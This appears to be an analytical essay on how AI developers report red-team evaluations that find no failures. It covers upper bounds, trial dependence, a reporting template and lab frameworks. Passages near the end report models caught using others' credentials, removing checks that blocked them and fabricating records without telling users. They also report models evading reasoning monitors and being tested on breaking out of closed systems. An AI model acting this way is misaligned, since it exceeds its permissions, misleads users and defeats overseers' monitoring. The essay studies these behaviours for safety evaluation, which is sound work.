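*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* briefly reviews nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Kaur found only one result in them with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and found no information on how far the trials depended on each other.

Kaur doesn't name the one result, but it is probably the Claude 2 test, in which the evaluation flagged 4 of 328 prompts. Even for that test, Anthropic didn't report the number of harmful answers. It did say that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its answers. Kaur treats this as a verbal description of the correlation that Anthropic should have given as a number in the card.

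The review is preliminary, and Kaur planned to publish a fuller audit separately. Kaur doesn't say how many results the nine documents contained, so readers can't tell what share the one complete result represents. The review also doesn't cover any card from the past year. Still, developers evidently have the numbers, since Anthropic reported exactly how many runs it had searched when it investigated the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

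### Six fields for a zero count

Kaur proposes a 22-field reporting template that a developer would complete for each model and each kind of harm before using the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several fields, such as statistical power, mainly matter for comparing models. The most important fields for a zero count are what counts as one trial, the number of trials, the dependence between them, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate, the detection rate on a model known to misbehave, and how closely the test matches deployment.

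Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting the messages within a red-team campaign as separate trials. Dependence can also be hidden in an ordinary list of prompts, because people often write many prompts from one template. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts, in 20 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Treating the prompts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.60%. The design effect is 3.4, which leaves about 147 effective trials, and putting that number into the usual formula gives a bound of 2.0%. Kaur advises against this shortcut, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends publishing the ordinary bound next to one from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. The beta-binomial bound in this example is 1.2%, so the bound that assumes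 independence is half as high as it should be, and the one from the shortcut is much too high.

The table shows the six fields for the two OpenAI results, based on the safety overview for the first and Business Today's report for the second.

| Field | No hidden reasoning seen in GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber within bounds 99.93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | Not given | Not given, but probably one run |
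| Number of trials | Not given | Not given, but at least 1,334 if the figure is a share of runs |
| Dependence between trials | Not given | Not given |
| 95% upper bound | Cannot be computed | 0.36% or lower if the runs were independent |
| Detection rate on a model known to misbehave | Not given | No planted control, but GPT-5.6 Cyber failed 5.51% of the time |
| Match to deployment | Unclear, since the related findings come largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring | Run without the safety prompts used in deployment |

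Because of the blanks in the first column, a reader of the overview cannot tell whether OpenAI looked at fifty transcripts or fifty thousand. The blanks do not show that OpenAI's tests were poor. Kaur points out that filling in the template mostly means publishing information a laboratory already has.

### A small study that reports its gaps

Even a small test can be reported carefully, as *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) shows. It studied whether four models give better answers when given a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user is. Human reviewers also checked whether the answers met a minimum safety standard, and found 13 failures in 360 cases.

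When the models also received instructions on how to adapt to the user's state, 6 of 72 cases failed, against 1 of 72 in the comparison group. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call this a "sparse, non-significant safety imbalance" and flag it for follow-up. They give the difference as 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7 and a p-value of 0.116. The interval shows that the instructions may have made no difference or may have made the models considerably less safe.

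With counts this small, one mistake by a reviewer could change the conclusion. If the reviewers had missed the single failure in the comparison group, the count would have been 0 of 72, and the same statistical test would have given a p-value of 0.028, which most researchers would call significant. That false zero would have made the instructions look more dangerous than the evidence warranted.

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues also report that one of their 3,840 planned scripted answers was missing. They did not generate it again or fill in a value. One missing answer out of 3,840 makes no practical difference, but reporting gaps can matter a great deal when a test finds no failures. Suppose a grader finds nothing harmful in 950 answers and cannot rate another 50. Counting all 50 as safe gives an upper bound of 0.3%, but if all 50 were harmful, the harmful share of the sample would be 5%. That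 worst case is unlikely, but answers that a grader cannot rate are often unusual, so it is risky to assume they resemble the others.

The main experiment also did not find that answers written for the user's correct state were reliably better than answers written for a wrong one. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call this "a non-detection, not evidence that the correct and mismatched states are equivalent". Altman and Bland urged medical researchers to make the same distinction. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues were testing a description of users' states that their own employer had developed, so the employer had an interest in a clearer success.

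### What company frameworks and laws ask for

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This qualitative standard doesn't specify a maximum failure rate or how many clean trials would demonstrate it, so OpenAI could meet the standard with a zero count and no upper bound on the failure rate.

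In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it has since introduced safety cases and now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. These changes are substantial, but "stronger evidence" is no more specific than "sufficiently minimized" about what a test that finds nothing has to establish.

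OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI describes its coverage by kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When OpenAI compares this framework with its Preparedness Framework, the numerical thresholds it mentions are legal limits on computing power. These limits can determine which models a rule applies to, but they don't set how often a model may fail or how confident the developer must be.

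A legal maximum for the failure rate might not help much. US aviation guidance set one for catastrophic failures, and engineers then found that no feasible test could confirm it for software. Requiring developers to publish the bound their tests reached would be more practical. Kaur also wants them to register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy. This would prevent developers from choosing the most flattering unit or category after seeing the results. Independent bodies would keep some test prompts secret and judge whether each test was adequate for the claim it was meant to support.

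### Several kinds of evidence

Developers can reply that they do not rely on any single zero count. OpenAI says it bases its decisions on fixed tests, observation of training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. In the adversarial tests, auditing agents with large amounts of computing power can change a task, watch what the model does and try again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI builds a new test to fill it.

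The company also tries to limit the damage if its conclusions are wrong. A zero count matters less when other safeguards would contain any undetected behaviour. OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the closed systems.

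In the last field of Kaur's template, developers are meant to say openly when they suspect that a harm is too rare for clean tests to rule out, and to name the evidence they rely on instead. This is a good reply to the complaint that no benchmark of practical size can rule out a very rare harm.

But the reply doesn't justify leaving out the denominator, since nobody can combine pieces of evidence without some idea of how strong each piece is. The combined evidence is also weaker than it seems if the methods share a weakness. Suppose three methods each miss half of all risky models and never flag a safe one. If they fail independently, all three miss a risky model 12.5% of the time, and three clean results cut the odds that the model is risky by a factor of eight. Now suppose that one risky model in five can evade every method, while each method still misses half of the risky models overall.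 All three then miss a risky model about 24% of the time, and three clean results cut the odds by a factor of only about four. Adding more methods with the same weakness can never raise that factor above five.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning could be a shared weakness of this kind, because developers use them in tests, training and deployment. In the findings Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests. Evaluation awareness could be another shared weakness.

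Kaur suggests that a safety case might one day be checked by adding up the most confidence that each piece of evidence could contribute. If a developer claimed more confidence than the total, the argument would be unsound. Kaur has not worked out how to add up different kinds of evidence, and doubts whether the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative judgements.
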